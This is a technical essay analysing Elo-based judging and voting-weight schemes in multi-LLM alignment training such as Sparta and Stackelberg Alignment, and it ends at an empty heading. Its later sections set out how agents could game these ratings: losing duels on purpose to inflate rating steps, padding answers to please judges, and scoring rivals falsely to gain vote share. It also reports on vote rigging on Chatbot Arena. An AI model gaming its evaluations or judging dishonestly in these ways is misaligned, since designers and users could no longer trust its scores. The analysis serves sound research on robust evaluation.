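Under Elo's rule, A loses points on average once its lead predicts more than 55% wins. Under Sparta's formula, the same small advantage earns A more points as its lead grows, up to 0.2 per duel. A model with this advantage over all its opponents could gain 40 points in a round of 200 duels, and 320 over the eight rounds.

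However, if the higher-rated model scores worse on average, its drift is negative and its lead shrinks. Given enough duels, the formula should rank two models by how well the judges score them. The rating gap depends on how long training has run as well as on skill, so it doesn't measure how much better one model is. A slightly better model has a slightly larger vote after one round and a much larger one after eight. For two equal models, $m$ is zero, so a lucky lead has no tendency to disappear.

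Jiang and colleagues describe the term as a reward for unexpected victories, so the program they ran may differ from the printed formula. Replacing the term with the forecast probability that the winner would lose would match their description. That probability is 0.08 when the favourite wins and 0.92 when the underdog wins. If wins and losses have the same average margin, the drift is then zero when the forecast matches the true win rate, as under Elo's rule.

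*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* gives the same term. Its K-factor falls from 10 to 5, which halves the drift but doesn't change its direction. Its minimum rating keeps the lowest-rated models from falling further but doesn't stop the highest-rated ones from rising. When a model beats one already at the minimum, the winner can gain points while the loser loses none, so the total of all ratings goes up.

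The successor's matchmaking may strengthen the drift early on because it tends to pair agents with very different ratings. In those duels the gap term is close to its maximum and the favourite usually wins. Choosing opponents at random would stop a high rating from bringing easier duels, although the formula would still lack a balance point. Pairing near-equal opponents, as Sparta tends to do, limits the drift more because the gap term is small when ratings are close.

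Another remedy is to let ratings decay. If every rating moves 20% of the way back to the average after each round, a model that gains 40 points a round levels off 160 points above the average, and one that gains 20 levels off at 80. Leads then depend on the size of the models' advantage and no longer on how long training runs, and a lucky lead fades by a fifth each round. Lowering the K-factor does neither, because it only makes each rating change smaller.

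### Judges that prefer answers like their own

Even a balanced formula can only adjust ratings according to the verdicts, and the verdicts depend on the ratings because higher-rated judges have more voting weight. If judges prefer answers that resemble their own, high-rated judges will help similar models win. Those models then gain weight as judges and favour the same kind of answer.

Suppose a group of ten has two camps, X and Y, with five models each. All ten write equally good answers, but every judge gives one extra point to an answer from its own camp. When an X model meets a Y model, four judges from each camp remain. With equal weights their preferences cancel. With total weights $W_X$ and $W_Y$, and a bonus of $b$ points for a judge's own camp, the X answer's advantage is

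$$b\,\frac{W_X - W_Y}{W_X + W_Y}$$

Suppose the X and Y models are equally good, but early luck takes the X models to a rating of 110 and the Y models to 90. With $b = 1$, X answers then score 0.1 points higher on average in every duel between an X model and a Y model. Under Sparta's formula, with its other terms close to 1, each such duel widens the lead by about 1%. Sparta's matchmaking would give each model about 83 of these duels a round. After two rounds the ratings would be about 152 and 48, and before the end of the third the Y judges would have no weight left.

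If Y's answers are better, whether Y catches up depends on the size of X's lead. Suppose Y's answers are better by 0.3 points. With ratings of 110 for X and 90 for Y, the votes give X an advantage of only 0.1 points, so Y wins on average and catches up. At 140 and 60, the votes give X an advantage of 0.4 points, so X keeps winning. The group can therefore correct the error only early on, while X's lead is still small.

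Elo's rule would restrain this loop, because a leader with a higher rating needs more wins to keep it. Whether this is enough depends on how the system turns ratings into weights. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of everything else that affects the score gap in a duel, such as luck and differences between prompts. If weights grow exponentially with ratings, as in the Bradley–Terry strengths, a small lead grows once the bonus $b$ exceeds about 1.25 times $s$. If the system uses ratings near 1500 directly as weights, the bonus would have to exceed about 11 times $s$. Direct weights are safer because they are nearly equal, but this also means that a better judge gets little extra weight.

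A cap works in a similar way. If no judge may have more than 1.2 times the weight of any other, camp X's advantage cannot exceed 0.09 points for each point of bonus. Any larger difference in quality would still decide the duel. But the cap also limits how much good judges can improve decisions. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, the two strong members needed more than 1.5 times the weight of the others before weighting made any decision better.

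### How far LLMs favour related models

Li, Patel and Du (2023) measured this preference in *PRD*. They selected long-form questions that had one answer written by a person and one by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Human experts chose GPT-3's answer 58.7% of the time, while GPT-3.5, a later model in the same family, chose it 72.5% of the time.

Much of GPT-3.5's apparent favouritism towards a related model may be a preference for whichever answer comes first. When GPT-3's answer came first, GPT-3.5 chose it 74% of the time and people chose it 58% of the time. When the human answer came first, both chose GPT-3's answer 59% of the time. Other models' choices also complicate the case for favouritism. Claude, which comes from a different company, chose GPT-3's answer 63.8% of the time, also more often than the experts did. GPT-4, which belongs to the same family as GPT-3, chose it only 55.5% of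 the time.

GPT-4 showed a clearer preference for its own answers. On a separate set of 80 open-ended questions, it gave itself a win rate of 85.6% against four other models, while people gave it 82.2%. The difference is small, but many judges in a group of clones or closely related models could share such a preference, and their errors would then add up.

These models are three years old, and the size of the effect probably differs in current ones. In Sparta Alignment, the more relevant similarity is among the ten models, which share a base model and training pairs. Sparta bars models from judging their own duels, which removes direct self-preference, but the eight judges may still share a preference with one of the duellists.

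### Why a stable set of weights can still be wrong

Li and colleagues proposed reducing self-preference by giving better models more weight as reviewers. Their method, Peer Rank, adapts PeerRank, which Toby Walsh proposed in 2014 for students who grade one another. In both methods, the grades that reviewers receive help determine how much weight their reviews carry.

Peer Rank starts with equal weights. Let $W_r^c$ be the share of comparisons that reviewer $r$ awards to contestant $c$, counting a tie as half a win, and let $\alpha_r$ be the reviewer's weight. Each contestant's score is

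$$\text{score}_c = \sum_r \alpha_r W_r^c$$

The method rescales these scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then divides each by their total to get the reviewers' new weights. It recalculates the scores with those weights and repeats the process until the weights stop changing. At that fixed point, each reviewer's weight equals the one calculated from the weighted reviews.

The result was good with real models. The table shows the Elo ratings that four sets of reviewers produced for five models on the 80 questions.

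| Model | GPT-4 alone | All models, equal weights | All models, Peer Rank weights | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1282 | 1165 | 1213 | 1236 |
| Claude | 1150 | 1104 | 1125 | 1127 |
| Vicuna | 883 | 930 | 912 | 920 |
| GPT-3.5 | 890 | 919 | 894 | 868 |
| PaLM-2 | 804 | 881 | 856 | 847 |

The average distance from the human ratings is 34 points for GPT-4 alone, 38 for equally weighted votes and 14 for Peer Rank's weighted votes. Weighting brought the gaps between the five models' ratings closer to those in the human ratings but didn't change the models' order. On single comparisons, the weighted group agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. For comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, Li and colleagues found that weighting raised agreement from 43.75% to 46.25%, a difference of two questions out of 80.

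GPT-4 and Claude together ended with 86.5% of the total weight. They were also the strongest models in the group in 2023, so concentrating the votes on them helped. The evidence for this comes from the human ratings, because the weights would also have stopped changing if the method had settled on the wrong reviewers.

For example, suppose there are five models, three in camp X and two in camp Y. Every reviewer prefers its own camp's answers and calls comparisons within a camp a tie. The X reviewers award each X model 75% of its comparisons and each Y model 12.5%. The Y reviewers award them 25% and 87.5%, respectively. With equal weights, an X model scores $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$ and a Y model scores 0.425. Rescaling turns these scores into 1 and 0, which gives the X reviewers all the weight. Repeating the process changes nothing, so the method has converged.

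The calculation doesn't take the quality of the answers into account. Camp X wins because it has three members. If the Y reviewers had started with more than half of the total weight, the same reviews would have converged on camp Y. Convergence is useful because it gives a definite answer, but here that answer depends on the starting weights. If the camps differ in quality, at least one of the two possible results must rank the models wrongly.

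Rescaling makes the outcome more extreme because it always gives the lowest-scoring reviewer a weight of zero, however small the differences between reviewers. Peer Rank also lets models review their own answers. Li and colleagues report that results got worse when they gave these self-reviews zero weight, so removing an obvious source of bias doesn't necessarily help.

### Rules that make a rank permanent

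The feedback loops described so far can raise a model's weight as well as lower it, so a model that starts winning can regain lost weight. Sparta prevents this recovery by permanently cutting the weights of low-ranked judges.

Jiang and colleagues say that the rule penalises persistent underperformance. But the rule uses the order of the ratings at a single point, the start of a round, so it doesn't measure persistence. The first judge to lose its vote has fought only about 200 duels. If the overall correlation of 0.21 between rating and performance applied at that stage, and both followed a bell curve, the lowest-rated of ten models would still have about a 37% chance of being better than average.

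The rule can also turn a trivial lead into a large one. In the earlier example of two camps of five, if all the Y models are rated a fraction of a point below the X models, the Y judges' weights after five cuts are multiplied by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Together they have about one full vote, against five for camp X. This gives X answers an advantage of about 0.67 points for each point of own-camp bonus, although the ratings are still almost equal.

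Read literally, the formula for the cut, $R_k \leftarrow \omega_k R_k$, multiplies the judge's rating itself, not just the weight of its scores. A model cut to zero would then also be rated as the weakest possible opponent, so the system would match it with other low-rated models and predict that it would lose. Jiang and colleagues present the rule as a way of weighting judges, so they may apply the multiplier only when calculating those weights.

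Sparta's ablation supports having some cut, since scores fell without it. But it didn't test recalculating the multipliers each round, so it doesn't show that the cut should be permanent. Recalculating them would keep weak judges out of the vote while letting an improved model return. A short test on questions with known answers would be better still, since a judge could then regain its vote by judging well, even if it keeps losing duels.

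*WarriorCoder* fixes ranks in another way. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *WarriorCoder*, had five open LLMs compete at writing code in order to produce training data for a smaller model. Two models answer each instruction and the other three vote. The ratings don't affect the weight of these votes. Instead, they count directly towards the score of each answer. For a duel between A and B, answer A receives

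$$0.7\,E_A + 0.3\,v_A$$

where $E_A$ is A's expected score under Elo and $v_A$ is its share of the votes. The formula adds these terms up when a model faces several opponents. The answer with the highest score goes into the training data.

If all three judges prefer B, A still has the higher score whenever $0.7E_A$ exceeds $0.7(1 - E_A) + 0.3$. That requires an expected score above 0.714, or a rating lead of about 160 points. If the judges prefer B by two votes to one, a lead of 50 points is enough for A. A large enough rating lead can therefore override even a unanimous vote, although Feng and colleagues explain the weight of 0.7 by saying that the ratings matter only when the judges are divided.

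If A usually writes better code than B, a narrow vote against A may well be a mistake, so it is reasonable to combine past results with the votes when choosing an answer. But if the system then updates A's rating with the combined result, the old rating would count twice, and a model 160 points ahead could never lose a duel. Updating ratings from the judges' votes alone avoids this loop, and the ratings then affect only which answers enter the training data.

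A smaller weight would limit the damage in either case. At 0.5 or below, a unanimous vote always stands, and at 0.25 or below, so does a vote of two to one. The published results can't show which weight is best. The smaller model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 47.6% to 80.5%. But it had only 6.7 billion parameters and was learning from models with up to 72 billion, so almost any sensible way of choosing among their answers might have helped.

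### Training every model on the winners' answers

Training adds a slower feedback loop because it changes the models themselves. After each round of Sparta Alignment, all ten models learn to write more like the winners, and the same models then judge the next round. If the winning answers have a recognisable style, the models may come to favour it when they judge as well as when they write.

The average distance between the ten models' answers fell from 0.178 to 0.142. Jiang and colleagues also trained a single model on its own judgments, and ten of its answers differed by 0.129 at first and 0.134 at the end. The difference in diversity between the group and the single model therefore shrank from 0.049 to 0.008. By this measure, the group lost most of the extra diversity that came from using ten different models.

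Two other measures fell less. A distance based on shared phrases went from 0.946 to 0.918, and one based on individual characters went from 0.732 to 0.722. An LLM's rating of the variety of the answers rose slightly, from 6.12 to 6.42. So the models were still wording their answers differently while the content converged.

Convergence isn't necessarily a fault, because models that learn to solve a problem correctly will agree more often. Performance on the same instruction-following task kept rising as diversity fell, though Jiang and colleagues see a trade-off and warn that the improvements may not continue indefinitely. Agreement on a correct answer and agreement on the judges' favourite style both reduce diversity, so a fall in diversity alone doesn't show which kind of agreement caused it.

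This loop doesn't necessarily help the leading model. Its answers already have the winning style, so it has less to learn from the pairs, and the others may catch up. Training can therefore narrow the spread of the ratings while strengthening the group's shared bias, which a designer who watches only the spread would miss.

Stackelberg Alignment seems to have kept more variety, though it used a different test, which measured each model's vocabulary separately. Hahn and colleagues tracked the type–token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. On mathematics problems, the ratio showed no downward trend over eight rounds, and the answers stayed between 100 and 135 words long. This is good evidence that no model began repeating itself or writing ever longer answers. But the ratio could stay the same even if a group of models wrote ten nearly identical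 answers. The training was also much shorter than Sparta's.

The simplest remedy is to keep some judges out of the training. Frozen copies of the original models would still have their own biases, but they wouldn't pick up the winners' style round by round. Another remedy is to draw some training pairs from questions with known answers. Those pairs would reward a correct answer even when the judges dislike how it reads.

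### Tiers that skill or luck could produce

Both training systems showed patterns that could come from real differences in skill. In Sparta Alignment, the ten models separated into tiers, with some staying near the top round after round and others moving towards the bottom. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the ratings distinguished reliable models from unreliable ones. They add that if weak models reached the upper tiers, their influence on the group's decisions could cause cascading errors.

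The link with test performance gives the tiers only limited support. The correlation was highest on Knowledge Crosswords (0.52) and on the hard and medium mathematics problems (0.5 and 0.4). The average over all 12 tasks was 0.21, so the other nine must average about 0.12. Even the 0.52 could easily be chance, because with ten models a correlation at least that far from zero would appear about 12% of the time if there were no real link.

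Tiers would also form without much difference in skill. Under the printed formula, the rating of a model with a tiny but steady advantage keeps rising. The ratings of equal models drift apart through luck, because nothing pulls them back together. Two camps of judges could also produce an upper and a lower tier. In each case the same models would stay on top for several rounds, which is the pattern Jiang and colleagues observed.

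Stackelberg Alignment's ratings settled by the fourth or fifth round, with a different model leading on each of two tasks. Hahn and colleagues interpreted the ratings as showing real differences in skill. But if each task's leader were picked at random from the eight models, the leaders would differ seven times out of eight.

The formula may explain why the ratings settle. Each rating change includes the factor $\tanh(\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's last 20 changes. For small values, $\tanh(\sigma)$ is about equal to $\sigma$. Once K has reached its minimum of 5, a change can be no larger than a quarter of the score gap multiplied by $\sigma$. Unless the gaps are typically above four points on the ten-point scale, each series of changes is smaller than the one before, which lowers $\sigma$ and shrinks the next changes further. Sparta's formula has a lower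 limit for $\sigma$, but the successor's printed formula does not, so the successor's ratings could stop changing even if the models' skills were still changing.

The choice of opponents may also contribute. In rounds four and five on mathematics and TruthfulQA, the model with the best final score was picked as an opponent less than half as often as it would have been if all opponents were equally likely. Hahn and colleagues consider this a sensible way to avoid duels that no other model can win. It also meant that the leading model fought about 12 duels a round instead of 16, just as the ratings were settling.

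Training the same models several times, with different random choices of prompts and opponents, would separate skill from reinforcement. If skill sets the ratings, the same models should finish on top each time. With ten models, two unrelated rankings have a rank correlation of at least 0.65 less than 5% of the time, so a higher correlation between runs would be good evidence that the ratings reflect skill or some other stable property, such as a style the judges like.

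Random starting ratings would test reinforcement more directly. A random half of the models would get a head start in one run, and the other half would get it in a second run. Under a rule that corrects itself, the final ratings should hardly depend on who had the head start. If they do, the difference between a model's final ratings in the two runs shows how much of a lead comes from starting ahead.

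A third control would need very little extra work, because Jiang and colleagues already ran Sparta Alignment on ten copies of one model to study diversity. The copies began with identical skill and trained on the same pairs. If their ratings also separated into lasting tiers, skill couldn't be the reason.

### Weights that depend on known answers

Outside checks can break all of these loops, because a known answer doesn't change when the ratings do. The weighted majority algorithm, a classic method from learning theory that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, shows how to use them. It starts all judges with a weight of 1 and follows the side with more total weight. After each decision, once the right answer is known, it halves the weight of every judge that was wrong. Methods of this kind are called multiplicative weights.

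The method comes with a guarantee that takes only a few steps to derive. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part leaves at most three-quarters of the total. With $n$ judges, the total after $M$ group mistakes is therefore at most $n(3/4)^M$. A judge that has made $m$ mistakes still has a weight of $(1/2)^m$, which can't be more than the total. Comparing the two gives

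$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n)$$

If the best of ten judges makes 10 mistakes, the group makes at most 32, no matter how bad the other nine are. The bound doesn't require independent errors, so it holds even if those nine are clones. It also doesn't require a starting estimate of who judges well.

The bound on the group's mistakes depends on the system learning the right answer. Suppose the system instead halves the weight of judges who disagree with the group's verdict. Two clones that share an error will outvote a third judge that is right, and the third judge's weight will be halved each time. After ten such duels, it is about a thousandth of its original size. The system counts none of these verdicts as mistakes by the group, so the bound doesn't limit how often the group is actually wrong. Duels that agents judge among themselves have this weakness whenever the results set voting weights.

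Stackelberg Alignment picks its prompts with EXP3, an algorithm that, like this method, multiplies weights after each result. EXP3 guarantees that the total reward stays close to what the best single prompt would have earned. But that reward comes from the judges' weighted scores, so if high-rated judges share a bias, EXP3 can efficiently find prompts that score well because of that bias.

Sparta's training data included about 10,200 medical exam questions and 7,500 school mathematics problems with known answers. When one model in a duel answers such a question correctly and the other doesn't, the system could cut the weight of each judge that scored the wrong answer higher. The two duellists don't judge, so their weights would have to stay unchanged, and the simple bound would no longer apply exactly. Having all ten models judge the same set of stored answers would avoid that problem.

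## Raising a rating without getting better

A rating scheme is incentive-compatible if an agent does best by trying to win its duels and by giving other agents' answers the scores it believes they deserve. Elo's rule meets only the first condition, because it rewards winning but gives agents no reason to score others honestly.

Training in Sparta Alignment rewards answers that win, regardless of rating, so the models aren't trained to seek higher ratings, but a person who controls one of them might have other aims. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn and colleagues concede that such a person could inflate the model's rating and corrupt the data that every other model learns from, and that the rating system is not a formal defence against this. A model never judges its own duels, so it can affect its rating only through what it writes, which opponents it meets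 and how it scores other models.

### Choosing opponents

Under Elo's rule, an agent can't gain on average by choosing its opponents if its rating and theirs are all accurate. But luck keeps moving ratings away from their true level, and *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022) points out that a player who knows this can exploit it. A misrated player's rating moves fastest against an opponent halfway between its current rating and its true one.

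The table shows the average rating change per duel for two agents with a K-factor of 32. One is rated 1400 but plays like a 1600, and the other is rated 1600 but plays like a 1400. The opponents' ratings are accurate.

| Opponent's rating | Underrated agent | Overrated agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | +1.9 | −1.9 |
| 1300 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 1500 | +9.0 | −9.0 |
| 1700 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 2000 | +1.9 | −1.9 |

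An agent can keep its average rating above its true level by choosing its opponents, even while trying to win every duel. After a run of bad luck, it can choose opponents near 1500 and recover quickly. After a run of good luck, it can choose much weaker or much stronger opponents and keep most of its extra points for longer.

Bodwin and Zhang asked whether some other rule could make a player indifferent between opponents. They proved that no rule can do this fully and also allow an unlimited ladder of players, each of whom usually beats the one below. Under Elo, a player's expected gain is K times the difference between the real and the predicted chance of winning. For this gain to be the same against every opponent, K has to be constant and the chance of winning has to rise in a straight line with the rating gap on some scale. That line eventually reaches 100%, which limits the length of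 the ladder. If each step adds 25 percentage points, the second player beats the first 75% of the time and the third always beats the first, so the ladder can't include a fourth.

A weaker version of the rule can make players indifferent between opponents rated fairly close to them, without guaranteeing this for distant ones. Bodwin and Zhang show that this version fits a system that the chess statistician Jeff Sonas proposed in 2002, in which the chance of winning changes linearly with the rating gap, up to 400 points. Sonas found that this line fitted games between strong players about as well as Elo's curve, but Elo's curve fitted better when he later included weaker players.

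In chess, too, a sensible safeguard can reward players for choosing weak opponents. Under FIDE's rules, as Bodwin and Zhang described them in 2022, a rating gap above 400 points counted as exactly 400. By the formula used here, the favourite's expected score then can't exceed 0.91. A player who is really 800 points stronger would score 0.99 on average and so gain about 0.08K per game, or 0.8 points with a K of 10. That gain doesn't shrink as the player's rating rises.

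Sparta's printed formula puts no cap on the reward for beating weak opponents. In the earlier example, a model rated 110 gained 0.67 points by beating one rated 100 by a margin of 0.8. Beating a model rated 80 by a margin of two would gain it 2.0 points. A model that has become worse than its rating would lose fewer points by facing opponents with the same rating. The gap term is then at its minimum, which Hahn and colleagues set at 0.01, so a loss lowers the model's rating by about a hundredth as much as a loss to an opponent with a distant rating.

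In both training systems, however, the program chooses the opponents, so agents have almost no way to raise their ratings by seeking out weak ones. Letting agents issue or decline challenges would make this possible again. Graded scores, as in ART, create the opposite incentive. A favourite can win and still lose points, so it would do best to avoid weak opponents altogether.

### Losing on purpose

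Some rating systems have rewarded players for losing. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) discusses two cases, the programming contests on TopCoder and the mobile game Pokémon Go. Both systems estimated how erratic each player's results were and multiplied rating changes by this volatility, since an erratic player's rating is probably less accurate. But a deliberately bad result also raises the volatility, and the larger gains from later wins can more than make up for the points lost.

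In Pokémon Go, as Bodwin and Zhang describe it, the losses also lowered the players' ratings so far that they faced only much weaker opponents and could choose whether to win or lose.

Plain Elo doesn't have this weakness if later opponents stay the same. If one copy of an agent wins today's duel and an identical copy deliberately loses it, the winner ends the day K points ahead. If both then get the same results against the same opponents, the lower-rated copy gains slightly more each time, but with a K of 32 it closes at most 4.6% of the remaining gap per duel, so it never overtakes the other.

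Ebtekar and Liu prove a similar guarantee for their own system, Elo-MMR, which rates contests with many players. It first estimates how well a player performed in each contest, and then sets the rating where the pulls from all these performances balance. Leaving out the starting estimate, the rating $\mu$ solves

$$\sum_k c_k \tanh\!\left(\frac{p_k - \mu}{b_k}\right) = 0$$

Here $p_k$ is the performance in contest $k$, and $c_k$ and $b_k$ set how much that contest counts. A better performance in any contest raises the left side, so $\mu$ has to rise to keep the equation true. A player would therefore never have earned a higher rating by doing worse in a past contest.

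This argument requires that $c_k$ and $b_k$ don't depend on how the player performed. If a bad result could increase the weight of later good ones, the later gains might outweigh the loss. The guarantee also assumes that the contests each player enters, the other players' ratings and how the others rank among themselves are all fixed, so it doesn't cover choosing opponents or affecting rivals' ratings.

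Jiang and colleagues cite Elo-MMR as a source for Sparta's rule, but their rule breaks the condition. It multiplies each rating change by $\tanh(\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's recent rating changes. A model can therefore raise its multiplier by making its results less consistent, much as players did in TopCoder and Pokémon Go.

Suppose a model could win every duel by exactly one point. Suppose also that $\kappa$ is 1, the gap term is close to 1, and $\sigma$ is calculated from the last 20 duels with a lower limit of 0.1. If the model always wins, its rating changes are all equal, so $\sigma$ stays at its limit and each win raises the rating by 0.10. After 21 duels, the rating has risen by 2.1.

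Now suppose the agent deliberately loses the opening duel by eight points. Its rating falls by 0.80, but $\sigma$ doubles, and each of the next 20 wins adds between 0.20 and 0.22 to its rating. After the same 21 duels, its rating has risen by 3.5. Losing one duel on purpose has increased its total gain by about two-thirds, so the printed rule isn't incentive-compatible for the agents that fight.

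Losing on purpose helps less when a model's honest results already vary. If its margins vary by about two points from duel to duel, $\sigma$ settles near 1.9 without deliberate losses, and the multiplier is 0.96. Losing on purpose could then raise the multiplier by no more than 4%, which wouldn't make up for the losses. Real answers to varied prompts probably produce uneven margins, so the fault may matter little in practice. It would also be harder to exploit if the program measured $\sigma$ over whole rounds, because a model would have to do badly for a whole round and would have at most seven others in which to recover.

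Stackelberg Alignment keeps the multiplier but makes the steps smaller. Under its formula, the same heavy loss would leave $\sigma$ at about its old level while K is 10, and at about half that level once K has fallen to 5. A single thrown duel therefore can't increase later gains as it does in Sparta.

The simplest fix is to make the step size (the K-factor) depend on something the agent can't change by losing. FIDE uses the number of games completed. A designer could also raise every model's K-factor after each round of training, when all the ratings become less certain.

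### Pleasing the judges

An agent that follows the rules and tries to win every duel can still raise its rating without giving better answers, if it learns what the judges like. It doesn't need to plan this or know about ratings, because training on the winners' answers teaches it the judges' preferences.

Sparta's judges preferred longer answers even when the conclusion was the same, which Jiang and colleagues say implicitly encourages the models to write in more detail. They also compared Sparta's training pairs with those from Self-Rewarding, a method in which one model judges itself. On a character-based measure that is sensitive to length, the gap between the winning and losing answers was more than twice as large in Sparta (0.066 against 0.029).

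Longer answers may also be better. Jiang and colleagues had an LLM score answers to medical questions for how informative, logical and comprehensive they were. Compared with the best starting model, Sparta's score for informativeness rose from 7.43 to 7.57, but its score for comprehensiveness hardly changed, from 6.69 to 6.73. Accuracy rose more clearly, from 59.9% to 66.2%. The models therefore learned something besides padding, but we can't tell from these figures how many duels answers won because they were longer.

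Elo's rule limits how far a trick like this can raise a rating. If padding an answer raises an agent's chance of beating otherwise equal agents from 50% to 60%, its rating climbs until it is 70 points above theirs and then stops. The effect on its vote depends on how ratings are converted to weights. Those 70 points add less than 5% if ratings near 1500 are used directly as weights, but 50% if the conversion is exponential. Under Sparta's printed formula, there is no level at which the rating stops rising.

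If every agent pads its answers, none has an advantage and the ratings return to where they were. The answers stay long, and an agent that goes back to short ones loses duels. The ratings would look normal throughout, so a designer has to check the answers too.

The successor's answers to mathematics problems didn't keep growing longer, but its GRPO training limited each answer to 256 tokens (word pieces), or somewhat under 200 English words. The average lengths were well below this limit, which is a good sign, but we can't tell how long the answers would have grown without it.

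A designer can also correct the ratings for length. Chatbot Arena has a version of its leaderboard that separates the effect of length from the effect of the model. The usual method adds a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model, so that a general preference for long answers affects this term instead of the rating. When long answers are actually better, the correction removes credit that the AI model earned. It also accounts only for features the designer thought to measure.

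### Marking down rivals

In both training systems, a model's voting weight depends on its duel results, not on how it judges, so giving false scores doesn't directly lower a judge's weight. Whether the judge gains anything from false scores depends on how each system converts ratings into weights.

Under Elo's rule with a shared K-factor, a judge's verdict on a duel between A and B moves points from one to the other and leaves the total unchanged. If ratings serve directly as voting weights, the judge's own share of the vote stays the same whichever side it takes. Pushing a rival below its true level may even hurt the judge later, because an agent loses points on average when it duels an underrated opponent.

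Converting ratings to voting weights exponentially gives a duel's judge a motive to favor one side. Suppose C, rated 1500, judges a duel between A, rated 1600, and B, rated 1400. An agent rated $R$ has weight $10^{R/400}$, and K is 32.

| Result | A's new rating | B's new rating | C's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1607.7 | 1392.3 | 29.4% |
| B wins | 1575.7 | 1424.3 | 31.3% |

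C increases its share of the total voting weight by nearly two percentage points if it prefers B to A, however good A's answer is. A is the leader and has far more weight than B or C, so taking points from A reduces the total weight by more than B's gain adds.

Sparta's permanent cut strengthens the incentive to game the ratings, because a model near the bottom can keep its vote by helping push another model below it.

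Averaging scores also gives a dishonest judge more power than counting votes would, because a judge can exaggerate its scores, while a vote counts the same however strong the opinion behind it. Suppose a judge thinks A deserves 8 and B deserves 6, but reports 1 and 10, which shifts its score gap by 11 points. In one of Stackelberg Alignment's groups of nine, with seven judges of equal weight, this moves the average gap by 1.6 points. In its group of four, with only two judges, it moves the average gap by 5.5 points.

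### Why honest judging needs known answers

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) study experts whose influence depends on their record. The experts predict events with two possible outcomes and want to be as credible as possible. Roughgarden and Schrijvers find that schemes under which experts do best by reporting honestly are closely related to proper scoring rules, which score a forecast so that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its real belief.

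The squared error is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a judge believes with probability $p$ that answer A is right, and reports $q$. Its expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. If its belief is 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21 and a report of complete certainty has one of 0.30. A system that reduces each judge's weight in proportion to this penalty makes honesty the best policy for the next weight.

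The absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, has the opposite effect. The same judge expects a penalty of 0.42 if it honestly reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it claims to be certain, so a judge trying to increase its weight will exaggerate every opinion.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers find that a good scheme that keeps experts honest is easy to design if the designer also measures the group's mistakes by squared error, and harder with other measures. For absolute error, they prove that no method can guarantee that the gap between the group's average error and its best expert's shrinks to zero over time when experts are selfish, even if the method doesn't try to keep them honest. Some methods can guarantee this when experts are honest, so selfishness weakens the possible guarantee even when the system eventually learns every outcome.

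Duels that agents judge among themselves lack those outcomes. The system could score each judge against the group's verdict, but the judge would then do best by predicting that verdict. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that A is right, but is 80% sure that the group will prefer B because B's answer is longer. Even though squared error is a proper scoring rule, the judge's best report for A would be 0.2, which hides its own opinion even when that opinion is correct.

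The score has to depend on something the judges don't decide. Prompts with known answers provide this, as they do for the weighted majority algorithm. The judges must not be able to tell which prompts have known answers, or they could judge those honestly and favour themselves on the rest.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of dishonest voting come from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where human visitors see answers from two unnamed models and pick one. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how far false votes could lift a chosen model. They used a copy of the site's records, with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, to avoid disturbing the real leaderboard. They had warned the site's operators in September 2024.

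Voting for the chosen model whenever it appears is the obvious approach, but it is slow because the site had over 190 models and each appeared in only about 1% of contests. Earlier work that Min and colleagues cite found that gaining one place took more than 10,000 contests for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

Votes on other models' contests can also help the chosen model. The simplest way is to vote against the model ranked one place above it, which lowers that rival's rating. The batch fit also carries a vote's effect to other models through chains of past results. Suppose T and V have met many times and won equally often, and V and W have each won 50 of their 100 contests. All three have the same rating. Someone then adds 25 votes for V over W. V has now won 60% of 125 contests, which puts it 70 points above W. T's even record against V keeps the two level,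 so T also ends up 70 points above W without taking part in any of the new contests.

Min and colleagues built two strategies on this idea. One used the full record of past votes to work out which vote would help most, and the other used only the public ratings. The table shows roughly how many places the chosen models gained.

| Strategy | Full knowledge, 20,000 rigged votes | Chosen model never appears | Half the contests anonymous | Smaller, more realistic test |
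|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only on the chosen model's contests | 4 | 0 | up to 3 | 2 |
| Vote on all contests, using past votes | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Vote on all contests, using public ratings | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Hiding the models' names is a weak protection. In the more realistic test, which used 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the program had to identify from the text which model had written each answer, and it was right about 79% of the time. Min and colleagues also used the live site to collect 180 answers from three models to new prompts, and the program identified 161 of them correctly.

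Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people lowered the rigged model by only about one place. Correcting the ratings for length didn't stop the rigging either. Rigged models still gained about four places on average, and one rose by up to 13, more than it had on the ordinary leaderboard.

These gains are measured in rank, so they don't show how far the ratings moved. In the main stress tests, the chosen model started at 92nd out of 129. If many models have similar ratings at that level, a small change in rating can move a model past ten others. Such a change would matter much less for voting weights than for a leaderboard, where rank is what matters.

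Min and colleagues tested three defences, with mixed results. Suspending voters who repeated the same choice many times removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest strategy. A statistical test for unusual voting caught more riggers, but those who also cast some normal votes mostly escaped it and kept most of their gain. The third defence was to discard votes that contradicted the existing ratings. When every vote against a favourite with an expected score above 0.7 was discarded, the strategies that used all contests still gained six or seven places.

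### What carries over to agents

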